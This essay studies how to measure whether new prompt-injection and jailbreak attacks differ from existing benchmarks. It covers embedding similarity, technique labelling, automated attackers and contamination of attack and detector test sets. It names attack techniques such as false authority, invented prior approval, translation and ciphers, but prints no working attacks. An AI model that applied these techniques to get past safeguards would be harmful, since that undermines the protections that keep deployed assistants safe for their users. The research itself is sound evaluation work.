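The subjects differ. In the scenarios by Jain and colleagues, the target might review expense claims, recommend research papers for acceptance, prepare shipping labels or sell items in a game. The attacker wants a claim approved, a weak paper accepted, a parcel redirected or an item for free. The lists of harmful requests cover crimes, disinformation and similar misuse. An attack that redirects a parcel and a request for help with a crime would probably have low similarity whatever techniques the attacker used. b3 also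 consists of attacks on invented applications with specific jobs, which may be why it scores highest.

A collection of ordinary expense claims, shipping notes and paper reviews, with no attacks in it, could well score higher than all six benchmarks because it would share so much vocabulary with the new attacks. Yet it would be useless for testing security, so the September caution about rankings is right. b3's score is seven times AgentHarm's, but that doesn't mean b3 covers seven times as many of the new attacks, or even that it covers more of them than AgentHarm does.

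### Samples and shortened texts

The b3 score is also limited by sample size. Bazinska and colleagues built b3 from 194,331 unique attacks that the players wrote, and the comparison used 250, or about one for every 780. A random sample of 250 is enough to estimate an average but far too small for finding matches. If the full collection held 100 near copies of a particular new attack, a random sample of 250 would include at least one of them only about 12% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show that people had never written attacks like the new ones, or even that the players of that one game hadn't.

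The encoder's input limit may have mattered more than cutting the texts at 2,000 characters. MiniLM normally processes only the first 256 word pieces of a text. English averages very roughly four characters per word piece, so 2,000 characters come to about 500 word pieces, and MiniLM would have encoded only about half of the longest truncated texts.

The limit also depends on the software. Tom Aarsen, answering a user's question for Sentence Transformers (luciancap001, in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*), explained that the model is limited to 256 word pieces in that library. The more general Transformers library lets it process 512, but it performs worse than if it had processed only the first 256.

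The encoder's length limit doesn't affect short attacks, and 15% of the winning attacks in the competition had fewer than about 100 characters, according to Lambda. The MHJ conversations are the most likely to be affected. If the researchers joined the turns of each conversation into one text, the encoder would have read mainly the opening turns, where a patient attacker often hasn't yet asked for anything harmful.

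### The similarity of 0.21 among the new attacks

The July text used the 0.21 as a baseline to show that the new attacks resemble one another more than they resemble the attacks in any existing benchmark. But the new attacks share scenarios with one another, while the benchmark attacks come from other scenarios or from none. Two attacks on the same expense reviewer will mention claims, receipts and approval even if they use different techniques.

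Shared scenarios could produce the 0.21. Suppose the sample is spread equally over the 21 scenarios, and two attacks have an average similarity of 0.80 if they come from the same scenario and 0.18 if they don't. The 0.80 is plausible for repeated openings with the same goal. The overall average would then be about 0.21.

| Pairs of new attacks | Share of all pairs | Average similarity | Contribution to the mean |
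|---|---|---|---|
| Same scenario | 1/21 | 0.80 | 0.038 |
| Different scenarios | 20/21 | 0.18 | 0.171 |
| All pairs | 1 | 0.21 | 0.209 |

The new attacks have a mean similarity to one another of 0.21 across the whole set, and 0.18 when only attacks from different scenarios are compared. The 0.18 would be a fairer baseline for the new attacks' similarity to b3, which is 0.14, because b3's attacks also come from different scenarios. Using it reduces the apparent gap from 0.07 to 0.04.

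If the sample was balanced, shared scenarios can't explain the entire gap. Even if all the attacks within each scenario were identical, attacks from different scenarios would need an average similarity of about 0.17 to bring the overall mean to 0.21. Something else would have to make attacks from different scenarios more similar to each other than the new attacks are to b3. It could be shared techniques, but it could also be the writing style of three language models or the office setting of many scenarios.

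If the sample was unbalanced, shared scenarios could account for the whole gap. If the 250 texts were spread equally over only ten scenarios, with the same 0.80 within each, attacks from different scenarios would need to average 0.144, practically the same as the b3 score. Researchers can't rule this out because the archive doesn't identify the texts.

### What the comparison does establish

The comparison shows that the new attacks differ in average content from all six existing collections, provided the 250 texts are a fair sample of the openings. The mean similarity among the new attacks was 0.21. If the new attacks and the b3 sample were fair samples from a single source, the mean similarity between them would also be about 0.21. The actual figure was 0.14, and it was lower for the other five collections.

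This result is modest but has some practical value. A developer who has tested a model on StrongREJECT has not tested it on anything much like these openings, and shouldn't assume that the model's results will carry over to an assistant that reviews expense claims. StrongREJECT wasn't designed for that purpose, so the difference isn't a defect in the benchmark.

The mean similarity can't test the stronger claim that the new attacks use techniques the pools lack. It can't even rule out copying, because a pool can contain a near copy of every new attack and still have a very low mean. If one text in the b3 sample had been a near copy of a particular new attack, with a similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.14, that attack's average similarity to the sample would have risen by only about 0.003.

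### Numbers that would have tested the stronger claim

A search for each attack's nearest neighbour in each complete collection, with a calibrated similarity threshold, would have shown whether the collections contain near copies. The researchers already had the tools for this. When Jain and colleagues counted unique successful attacks in an earlier version of the paper, they checked that the result stayed the same if they treated texts with a MiniLM similarity of at least 0.95 as duplicates. Lambda used the same cut-off in the competition data to look for failed attacks that were almost identical to winning ones, and found one for roughly 9% of the winners. Even if a search across benchmarks found no copies, the techniques might not be new, because an attacker can use an old technique in entirely new words.

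To separate technique from subject, researchers need attacks with the same goal. They could create these by applying techniques from b3 to the new scenarios, for instance to get an expense claim approved. If the rewritten attacks' mean similarity to the b3 sample was also about 0.14, a change of goal would be enough to explain the published score. If it was well above 0.14, the goal alone would not explain the score. A difference in technique would then be more likely, although differences in writing style would remain a possible cause.

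The competition provides a second control of this kind. Lambda sorted the 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters and found that 664 of them (46%) belonged to four clusters that each included wins in several scenarios. In one of these four, the attacker invents a prior approval, which worked both on a target that processed expense claims and on one that reordered industrial supplies. The other six clusters were each concentrated in a single scenario.

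Researchers could measure the similarity between attacks that use the invented approval in different scenarios. A similarity of about 0.15 would show that two attacks can share a technique and still score as low as the new attacks did when compared with b3. People would need to read the attacks to classify them by technique, because an encoder that groups texts partly by subject might separate attacks that share a technique.

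A second encoder would show how far the result depends on MiniLM. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* recommends all-mpnet-base-v2 as the library's best general-purpose encoder for quality. It describes MiniLM as five times faster, but speed hardly matters for 1,027 texts. The scores would probably change, so the useful checks are whether the six benchmarks stay in the same order and whether the new attacks remain closer to one another than to b3. Agreement between the two encoders would strengthen the evidence that the new attacks differ in content from the benchmarks. It would add little evidence that they use new techniques, because both encoders are general-purpose and could be responding to the same differences in subject.

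Comparing the six existing benchmarks with one another would also help. If b3 and MHJ, both written by people trying to break models, had a mean similarity of only 0.06, then a score of 0.06 between MHJ and the new attacks would not be unusual.

Researchers can still run most of these tests, since the release includes transcripts of all 945 battles. They could also compute similarity scores for the attacks that succeeded instead of the openings. The attacker won 108 battles by the main scoring method in the September version, and scores for those winning attacks would come much closer to answering the question that the July abstract raised.

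## What can make similarity low when the attack technique is not new?

An attacker can use an old technique for a new goal, in a new scenario, at a different length or in another language. Each of these changes can lower the attack's similarity to everything in a pool, including attacks that use the same technique.

### Why topic outweighs technique

Developers usually train general-purpose encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for encoders that represent writing style, describes this training data as mainly search data and sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other. In such data, matching texts are nearly always about the same subject, however they are phrased, so the encoder learns to represent the subject.

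Most of these encoders also give each text a single embedding, whatever the comparison is for. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) gives the example of a news article about a business deal in Japan. The article belongs with business news when sorted by topic and with news from Japan when sorted by country, but an encoder trained without instructions gives it the same embedding in both cases. Sorting attacks by goal likewise groups them differently from sorting them by technique.

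Here are four harmless notes, with two goals and two techniques:

| | Goal: get the ferns watered | Goal: get a ladder back |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The head gardener orders you to water the ferns. | Management requires every borrowed ladder back by noon. |
| **Story** | Once upon a time, a thirsty fern waited for someone to bring it water. | In a far-off kingdom, a lost ladder dreamed of going home to its shed. |

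Suppose an encoder gives each note an embedding with a topic part and a technique part at right angles to each other, and the topic part accounts for 80% of the squared length. The similarity of two notes is then

similarity = 0.8 × (1 if they share a topic, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (1 if they share a technique, otherwise 0)

If the pool contains only the gardener's order, the note from management scores 0.20 and looks new, even though it uses the same technique as the order. The fern story uses a technique that is missing from the pool, but it scores 0.80 and looks like a near copy. Any threshold between 0.20 and 0.80 misclassifies both.

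Real encoders mix the two parts, and the balance varies between encoders. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) tested several encoders on French and English texts and found that writing style affects how widely the embeddings spread, but topic has a stronger effect. Style had more effect in some encoders, including one from the MiniLM family, and little or no effect in others, such as voyage-2.

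### A direct test on attack templates

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis tested whether embeddings group attacks by technique. They took 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and replaced the words stating each attack's goal with a placeholder. A language model labelled each template with every technique it used, from a list of 34. The researchers then sorted the embeddings into 33 clusters without using the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the labels.

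The encoder F2LLM ran with and without the instruction "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." Qwen3-Embedding-8B ran without one. The main score was adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. The table also gives the share of template pairs that landed in the same cluster.

| | F2LLM with instruction | F2LLM without | Qwen3 without |
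|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with technique labels | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Same benchmark, same techniques | 47.8% | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Same benchmark, different techniques | 9.3% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| Different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Different benchmarks, different techniques | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Grouping the templates by source benchmark, without an encoder, gives an agreement of 0.40. The benchmark's name is therefore a better guide to a template's techniques than the clusters from either encoder without an instruction. The instruction raises agreement, but part of the gain comes from the ASB benchmark, whose 2,000 templates are combinations of five wrappers and 400 tool names. Without ASB, the encoder with the instruction scores 0.37 and grouping by benchmark scores 0.32.

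The comparison between benchmarks matters most here because researchers who compare new attacks with a pool are also comparing texts from different sources. Two templates from different benchmarks almost never shared a cluster, and using the same techniques didn't make them more likely to. The instructed encoder's map separated a cluster of 800 ASB templates from a cluster of 738 templates, mostly from two other benchmarks, even though the main techniques in both were a plain command with added emphasis.

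This test counts techniques as the same only if the sets of labels are identical. When one of the researchers labelled 300 templates and competition attacks by hand, only 56% received the same set as the model had given them. Even when the clusters are separate, a template's closest match in another benchmark may still share its technique. But the test shows that low similarity between two collections is weak evidence that they use different techniques.

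### Scenario, length, language and small edits

Since the goals had been masked, the gap between benchmarks probably comes from the rest of their wording. Each benchmark has its own stock phrases, tool names and kinds of document. The wording of newly generated attacks can depend even more on the scenario. AUTOPI, an automated attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built, gives its attack-writing model the document that will contain the attack, so that the attack can match the document's style and format. A false error message in a news article and one in a bank record could then use the same technique but share very little vocabulary. AUTOPI also gives the model an example attack for most of the techniques it requests, but only about 3% of the attacks from one run followed the example and changed only the goal.

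Length matters because many encoders average over all the word pieces in a text. A technique that takes up 20 words makes up about 65% of a 31-word attack but only 9% of a 219-word one. These shares are only a rough guide to the effect, because each word piece's numbers also depend on its neighbours. In tests against the same model, 31 words was the median length of successful attacks from AUTOPI's sweep through a list of techniques, and 219 was the median for a rival attacker called CtH. English text averages very roughly 1.3 word pieces per word, so a typical CtH attack has about 285, and MiniLM's limit of 256 would cut off its end. If the attack stated its false authority only in the last sentence, the cut would remove the technique.

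A change of language can hide a match. One AUTOPI attack succeeded against a travel assistant with an instruction written entirely in French. An encoder trained mainly on English would probably give that attack a low similarity to an English pool, even one containing the same instruction. The taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use counts translation as a technique, but it's an old one that an attacker can add to any other. For this reason, their labelling rules require labellers to decode hidden text before checking for other techniques. Researchers can likewise translate and decode every text before embedding it, and record the original form separately.

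Encoding a request can also raise similarity. Two requests in the same cipher are both unusual strings of letters, so an encoder may place them close together even if they have nothing else in common.

Smaller edits lower similarity less, but their effects add up. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* found that readability, sentence complexity, function words such as "the" and "of", and to a lesser extent punctuation partly explain where a text's embedding lies. An attacker who breaks up long sentences and simplifies the vocabulary could therefore move an attack's embedding away from the original's without changing how the attack works. Damianakis and Psounis cite work on RL-Hammer, a trained attacker, that found attackers rewarded for variety tend to exploit the diversity score in unintended ways.

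### What cosine similarity measures

Even when two texts match in topic, length and language, their similarity score depends on how the encoder was trained. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosine similarity is arbitrary for some models. The paper studies recommender systems that learn an embedding for each user and each item, such as a film, and use the dot product of the two to predict how much the user will like the item.

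Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (6, 2). The predicted scores are 6 + 2 = 8 and 6 − 2 = 4, and the cosine similarity of the films is 0. Now multiply the first number of each film by 3 and divide the user's first number by 3. The films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2, 2). The predicted scores are still 8 and 4, but the films' similarity is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Under one common training method, both versions are equally good solutions, so the data don't determine the similarity. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a valid solution in which every item has a similarity of 0 to every other item.

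Their proof covers only linear models. A second training method, which penalises large numbers in the user and item embeddings separately, gave a unique answer, but they left open whether it was the best one. They expected deep models, including text encoders, to have similar or worse problems, but didn't demonstrate this.

Bouhsine (2026) replied in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem is caused by training, not by cosine similarity itself. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, the model can't drift between equivalent versions, because stretching one dimension would break that constraint. Dividing by the length only after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed the angles. Bouhsine lists sentence-transformers, the family that includes MiniLM, among the models that normalise during training.

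If that's right, the specific flaw that Steck and colleagues proved doesn't affect the MiniLM scores in the six-benchmark comparison. Bouhsine also concludes that cosine scores from these encoders "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but the proof shows only that stretching can't change the angle. A well-defined angle between two attacks can still depend mostly on their topics.

Common words may also lower similarity scores. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines from BERT, an older language model, consistently underestimated the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, even when the same word appeared in two contexts. If sentence encoders have the same bias, attacks written in everyday language would seem less alike than they are. However, the study compared single words in a model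 without special training for sentence similarity, so it is only a reason to check sentence encoders for this bias.

### The embedding check in AUTOPI

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis compared labels and embeddings on the same successful attacks. Their system prompts a language model to write an attack for each of 132 narrow techniques, grouped under 34 broader ones. They worried that AUTOPI's attacks would look varied only because they had used the same list of techniques to write and label them, so they added a check that doesn't use the list.

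They first substituted placeholders for each attack's goal and any names, addresses, account numbers and quoted strings it mentioned. They then embedded the attacks twice, with the instructed F2LLM encoder from *SoK* and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B without an instruction. To make the comparison fair, they averaged over samples of 98 successful attacks per attacker, all from AgentDojo scenarios with the same target model.

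The full version of AUTOPI tries a fixed template first, then works through the list and reworks the attempts that fail. The short version stops before the reworking, and another version only rewrites the template. The three other attackers in the comparison are PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, CtH, a model trained against increasingly robust targets, and AutoDojo, which uses a language model to improve its attacks step by step.

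| Attacker | Techniques in 98 successes | Mean distance, F2LLM | Vendi score, F2LLM | Mean distance, Qwen3 | Vendi score, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, full sweep | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 | 0.48–0.50 | 10.6–11.8 |
| AUTOPI, short sweep | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 | – | – |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 | 0.53 | 13.9 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 | lowest | lowest |
| CtH | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 | 0.48–0.50 | 10.6–11.8 |
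| AUTOPI, template rewrites | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 | 0.48–0.50 | 10.6–11.8 |
| Fixed template alone | 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | – | – |

For Qwen3, the researchers give one range for three of the attackers. They report that AutoDojo came last among the adaptive attackers but don't give its score. The dashes mark unreported results.

With F2LLM, the full sweep has a slightly higher mean distance than PIMiner and the same Vendi score. With Qwen3, PIMiner scores higher on both, although the full sweep used more techniques according to the labels. CtH also scores in the same range as the full sweep with Qwen3, even though more than 99% of CtH's successful attacks claim authority and 95% argue that the target has an obligation, while no technique appears in more than 72% of the full sweep's. The Qwen3 scores must therefore reflect something other than the mix of techniques, which may be length. The median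 successful attack has 31 words for the full sweep, 112 for PIMiner and 219 for CtH, so PIMiner and CtH attacks have far more room for incidental wording.

The lack of an instruction may also matter, but this check can't show how much, because the two runs differ in both the encoder and the instruction. The *SoK* test kept the encoder the same and found a clear gain from the instruction. Running Qwen3 with the same instruction would be useful, especially as *Lend Me Your Eyes* found that Qwen3-Embedding follows an instruction about what to compare in nearly all cases.

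Part of the disagreement comes from repetition. The fixed template alone succeeded in 98 scenarios, and AUTOPI stops at its first success, so each of its sweeps contains that text 98 times once the goals are masked. The short sweep has 230 successes, so about 18% of its pairs are two copies of the same text, with a distance of 0. The full sweep has about 400 successes, and about 6% of its pairs are copies. The copies lower the mean distance and the Vendi score. They also lower the technique count, because each copy in a sample of 98 takes the place of an attack that might have shown another technique. After the 98 scenarios were dropped, the full sweep led PIMiner with both encoders in samples of 132. With F2LLM, its mean distance was 0.52 against PIMiner's 0.44, and its Vendi score was 14.9 against 10.1. Its lead in techniques also grew, from 2.5 (22.9 against 20.4) to 5.2 (26.0 against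 20.8).

On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, PIMiner looked more diverse by technique labels and AUTOPI looked more diverse by embedding distance. In samples of eight successful attacks, PIMiner used 16.9 techniques and AUTOPI's full sweep used 8.8, but the sweep's attacks lay further apart (0.61 against 0.57 with F2LLM, and 0.62 against 0.59 with Qwen3). Each PIMiner attack combined 5.2 techniques on average, compared with 1.6 for the sweep. In a small sample, an attacker can therefore reach a high technique count by combining many techniques in each attack, even if its attacks resemble one another. Embeddings are a useful check on that, but they are less useful for deciding which attacker uses more techniques, since the answer can change with the encoder.

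### Ways to separate technique from topic

Masking the goal is the simplest remedy, but it leaves the scenario in place and can miss words linked to the goal. In the *SoK* test, ASB's tool names stayed in the templates, and each name matched one goal. Masking can also remove the technique. If an attacker hides a request in a cipher and the researcher replaces the whole encoded string with a placeholder, no sign of the cipher may remain.

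The projection that Beutel and colleagues used, which subtracts the goal's part of each embedding, doesn't require anyone to find the right words. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in the full embeddings. For prompt injection, the four methods they compared had almost the same overall diversity, from 0.20 to 0.23, but their style diversity ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. However, each independent goal removes one more dimension. MiniLM embeddings have 384 dimensions, so 384 sufficiently varied goals would leave nothing to compare. AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals would remove at most 27 dimensions, but the 7,826 in the PHANTOM dataset could remove all of them.

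Researchers can avoid the problem by writing attacks for every combination of technique and goal, as in the table of notes, and comparing only attacks with the same goal. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Beyond AUROC* to test jailbreak detectors. One published set of attacks used the same request throughout and varied mainly in the string of characters added at the end. The researchers put 850 different requests into the same kind of attack, and also tested the requests without the added string. This let them see whether a detector was responding to the attack's construction or to one particular request.

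However, the new combinations may not be real attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues reused the old strings without tuning them to the new requests, so some may no longer work. A language model can write the combinations instead, but it may not use the technique it was asked for. Of 132 successful attacks from AUTOPI's sweep, 78% showed the broader technique the system requested. Matching is also impossible when a pool has no attacks with the relevant goals, unless researchers rewrite the pool's attacks too.

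An encoder instructed to focus on strategy is easy to apply to existing collections, but it must have been trained to follow instructions. *Lend Me Your Eyes* tested whether encoders could match customer messages by either emotion or intent, as instructed. An encoder without that training matched by the requested attribute only about half the time, no better than if the instruction had been ignored. The wording of the instruction matters too. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) tried ten variations per model on statements about policy problems, and the best improved the score by 0.080. A researcher who tries several instructions and reports only one could change the result, so it's better to fix the wording in advance. Even with its instruction, F2LLM failed to group attacks from different benchmarks that used the same techniques.

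Style encoders are another option. Developers train some of them on pairs of texts by the same author about different topics, which *STEB* describes as a way to make the embeddings independent of content. But an author's style isn't an attack technique, so such an encoder might group a language model's false-authority attacks with that model's fictional stories, and separate false-authority attacks written by two different people.

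Labels measure technique most directly, since a person or a model reads each attack and names how it works, but they have errors and gaps. For *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis had the same language model label each text three times and counted a technique if at least two runs agreed. The average overlap between the runs' sets of techniques was 0.90, but three runs of one model can share the same mistake. The provider's safety filter also blocked some requests, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes on AgentDojo and 5% of CtH's from the count. In *SoK*, only one person checked the model's labels, so nobody knows how often two people would agree.

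Labels also depend on the list of techniques. If a labeller has to choose from 34 techniques, an attack that uses a new one may be given the closest existing label. Researchers could add an "other" category and read everything in it. They could also read the attacks furthest from the pool in embedding space. Many of these differ from earlier attacks only in topic, but some might use a technique that isn't on the list.

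## When does overlap with known attacks count as contamination?

Overlap between two test pools counts as contamination only when a developer trains or tunes a model or defence on one and then tests it on the other. For example, JailbreakBench includes some behaviours from AdvBench, so a model trained to refuse the AdvBench requests has already been trained on part of JailbreakBench.

The purpose of the test also matters. Suppose the library's filter blocks a new false-authority attack because its training data included other false-authority attacks. The result is fair evidence for a vendor's claim that the filter recognises false authority, since the text was new, but it is not evidence that the filter stops techniques absent from its training data. Shared techniques alone are not contamination, but they can make a test easier than it appears.

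### How attacks leak and how this changes the success rate

If a share c of a pool has leaked, the measured ASR, as a share of attempts, is

measured ASR = c × (ASR on leaked attacks) + (1 − c) × (ASR on the other attacks)

Suppose 40% of the attacks have leaked, and 5% of those succeed against the target, compared with 30% of the rest. The measured ASR is 20%, although 30% of comparable new attacks would succeed. Most leaks probably lower the score, but not all do.

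Attacks can leak into a model's pretraining data, much of which comes from the web. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, distinguish leaks of test questions alone from leaks that include the answers. For an attack, the correct answer is usually a refusal. A research paper that labels a text as an attack might help a model recognise it, while a forum post that pairs the same text with the forbidden answer might teach the model to comply. Pretraining leaks could therefore lower or raise the ASR. Ravaut and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding test data from four ordinary benchmarks to GPT-2's pretraining raised its scores on all the tasks, but this doesn't settle the direction for attacks, because web text may pair them with the wrong answer.

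The effect of safety training is easier to predict because developers pair attacks with refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its training data from HarmBench. It wrapped each harmful request in several jailbreaks and kept the 830 to 1,330 examples where the model refused the bare request but answered the wrapped one. It measured ASR on two other collections. The trained model's ASR on HarmBench would have understated its vulnerability to new attacks.

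Training can also target features that many attacks share. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers may increasingly make their systems refuse prompts with known jailbreak characteristics. That would lower the ASR on familiar attacks even if no test item had leaked. The systems would be better protected against those attacks, but the score would be a poor guide to how they handle unfamiliar ones.

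Splitting one collection into training and test sets doesn't always prevent a leak. *SafeInt* (2025) trained its defence on jailbreaks made from 128 AdvBench requests, tested it on jailbreaks made from another 150, and states that the two sets don't overlap. But *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that AdvBench contains many duplicate behaviours, so two different items can ask for the same thing. *SafeInt* also made both sets with GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, so success on the test set would show little about how the defence handles other attack techniques.

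### Leaks into detectors

Detectors classify texts as attacks or harmless. Their developers tune them on collections of both, often the same public collections that others use as tests. If a detector was tuned on the test attacks, it will probably catch more of them, and the measured attack success rate (ASR) of the whole system will be too low.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten detectors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. The best detector overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones. Contamination could explain this drop, but Young notes that this is unproven. The new prompts also presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, while many of the public ones were openly harmful, so a detector that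 had never seen either set might show a similar gap.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts seem to be harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A detector that lets nearly everything through, such as LlamaGuard-3-8B, therefore scores higher on the public set. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but with the harmless prompts removed, it caught roughly 22% of the public attacks and 19% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's detection rate still drops sharply after the same correction, from about 91% to 30%.

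A detector can also gain an unfair advantage without seeing any copies. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 datasets that shared no exact copies of attacks, only of harmless texts. The detectors' AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text, was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time.

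The detector had probably learned to recognise the datasets. Six of them contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so a text's formatting could reveal whether it was an attack. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Near copies within a single dataset may also have contributed, because the duplicate check compared only texts from different datasets.

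Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, measure the effect of near copies by scoring their detector twice, once with texts split at random between training and test, and once with near copies kept on the same side of the split. They call the difference in score a "leakage premium". Their rule for near copies compares five-character sequences, so it can miss a paraphrase, and a small premium doesn't rule out leakage through shared meaning or dataset style.

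### When the tested model helped write the attacks

A model can write attacks for a benchmark and later be tested on them. This isn't contamination unless someone also trains the model on those attacks, but it can bias the score in a similar way.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured this bias on translation. Three models each wrote a test, and each translated the texts in all three tests. When an independent program graded the translations, each model ranked on average 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own test than on the others' tests. When the model that wrote the test also graded it, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. In *Silencer* (2025), another study of model-written benchmarks, some models did relatively worse on them, so the bias doesn't always favour the tested model.

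Neither result transfers directly to attacks. A model might be unusually susceptible to attacks in its own phrasing, which would raise the ASR, or unusually good at recognising them, which would lower it. The bias is clearer when researchers keep only the attacks that beat a particular model, which raises that model's ASR, as the replays by Jain and colleagues showed. Researchers who compare models on such a pool should therefore report results separately for the models used to select the attacks.

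### Shared words and shared meaning

The simplest way to look for leaks is to search for sequences of words that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI used 13-word sequences for GPT-3, and many later checks copied that length. Take this harmless note:

The head gardener orders you to water the ferns in the hall before noon.

The example has 14 words, so it contains two 13-word sequences. Changing "orders" to "asks" alters both, and a 13-word check finds no match. A 7-word check still finds four matches after the changed word, but it would miss a full paraphrase such as "Give the plants in the hall a drink this morning, on the head gardener's instructions."

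Shorter sequences catch more edited copies but also more stock phrases that unrelated texts share. A 13-word check also cannot match any attack shorter than 13 words, such as the eight-word AdvBench request that Fomin prints as an example.

Comparing embeddings can catch the paraphrase of the gardener's note, but it can also match texts that only share a topic, so the similarity threshold needs calibration. In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues combined embeddings with a second check. According to Ravaut and colleagues, Yang's team was looking for "rephrased samples", training texts with the same meaning as a test item but different wording. The team used embeddings to find the closest training texts and then asked GPT-4 whether any of them was too close to the test item.

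### The ESLD audit

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, May 2026) applied word and embedding checks to attack collections. The paper's detector, also called ESLD, reads the internal activity of a guard model, a language model trained to label texts as safe or unsafe. To test the detector on sources distinct from its training sources, Narendra started from more than 30 public datasets of attacks and harmless texts.

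For each dataset, Narendra measured the share of texts that had a 7-word or 13-word sequence in common with the other datasets of the same class. Narendra then used the encoder MPNet to find each text's nearest neighbour in those datasets, and counted the texts whose similarity to that neighbour was at least 0.70 or 0.85. A dataset was admitted only if at most 5% of its texts matched on a 13-word sequence and at most 5% matched at 0.85 similarity. The 7-word and 0.70 results didn't affect admission.

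| Dataset | 7-word match | 13-word match | Similarity ≥ 0.70 | Similarity ≥ 0.85 | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART (attacks) | 4.73% | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% | Yes |
| BeaverTails (attacks) | 2.13% | 0.00% | 0.27% | 0.00% | Yes |
| AgentDojo (attacks) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Yes |
| Dolly (harmless) | 0.47% | 0.07% | 3.33% | 0.87% | Yes |
| AdvBench (attacks) | – | "low" | – | about 15% | No |
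| HarmBench (attacks) | – | – | – | about 10% | No |

AdvBench passed the 13-word check (Narendra gives no exact figure), but about 15% of its 520 requests, or about 78, had a near duplicate elsewhere. The word check may have found so little partly because the requests are short. Some harmless datasets instead failed the word check because their texts followed templates. It is unclear why Narendra lists WildJailbreak as excluded, since its near-duplicate rate of about 3.5% is below the ceiling.

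The zeros for AgentDojo don't rule out overlap. Narendra compared it with three other collections of indirect injections, and an encoder can give a low similarity score to attacks from different benchmarks that use the same technique. Narendra describes 0.85 as a strong paraphrase match but doesn't report how often matches at that threshold were correct for attacks.

The audit also checked only ESLD's own training data. The four underlying guard models had their own training data, which could include any of the admitted datasets. Only WildGuard-7B outperformed ESLD on direct attacks, by 2.6 percentage points, and Narendra notes that it was trained on closely related data.

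The 5% ceiling may not keep the error in the ASR within 5 percentage points, because training on copies of some test items can also improve results on the others. If leaks affected only the copied items, the ASR could be at most 5 points too low, even if a defence stopped every leaked attack and would otherwise have stopped none of them.

### What training on semantic duplicates does

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (February 2026) measured this wider effect in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, using coding and reasoning benchmarks, not attacks. They call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even when the wording differs.

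They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They embedded all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total. For each coding problem, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine similarity to it and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model then checked the flagged pairs.

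The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the equivalent or exact pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs. It did worse when one problem was only part of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces, the harder of the two coding benchmarks.

Between 60% and 85% of the candidates with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, so high similarity was a good reason to look closer but not proof of duplication. The researchers found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. A 13-word check would have removed only 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates and 6.09% of the CodeForces ones. This comparison favours embeddings, because the researchers used them to find the duplicates and couldn't count any that the embeddings missed.

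They then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They tried exact copies, semantic duplicates and texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates. The table gives accuracy first on the half with copies in training, then on the other half, but has only one figure for the similar texts. The ranges cover several versions of the training data. MuSR consists of murder mysteries and ZebraLogic of logic puzzles.

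| Benchmark | No extra training | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates | Similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% | 65.3–68.6% |
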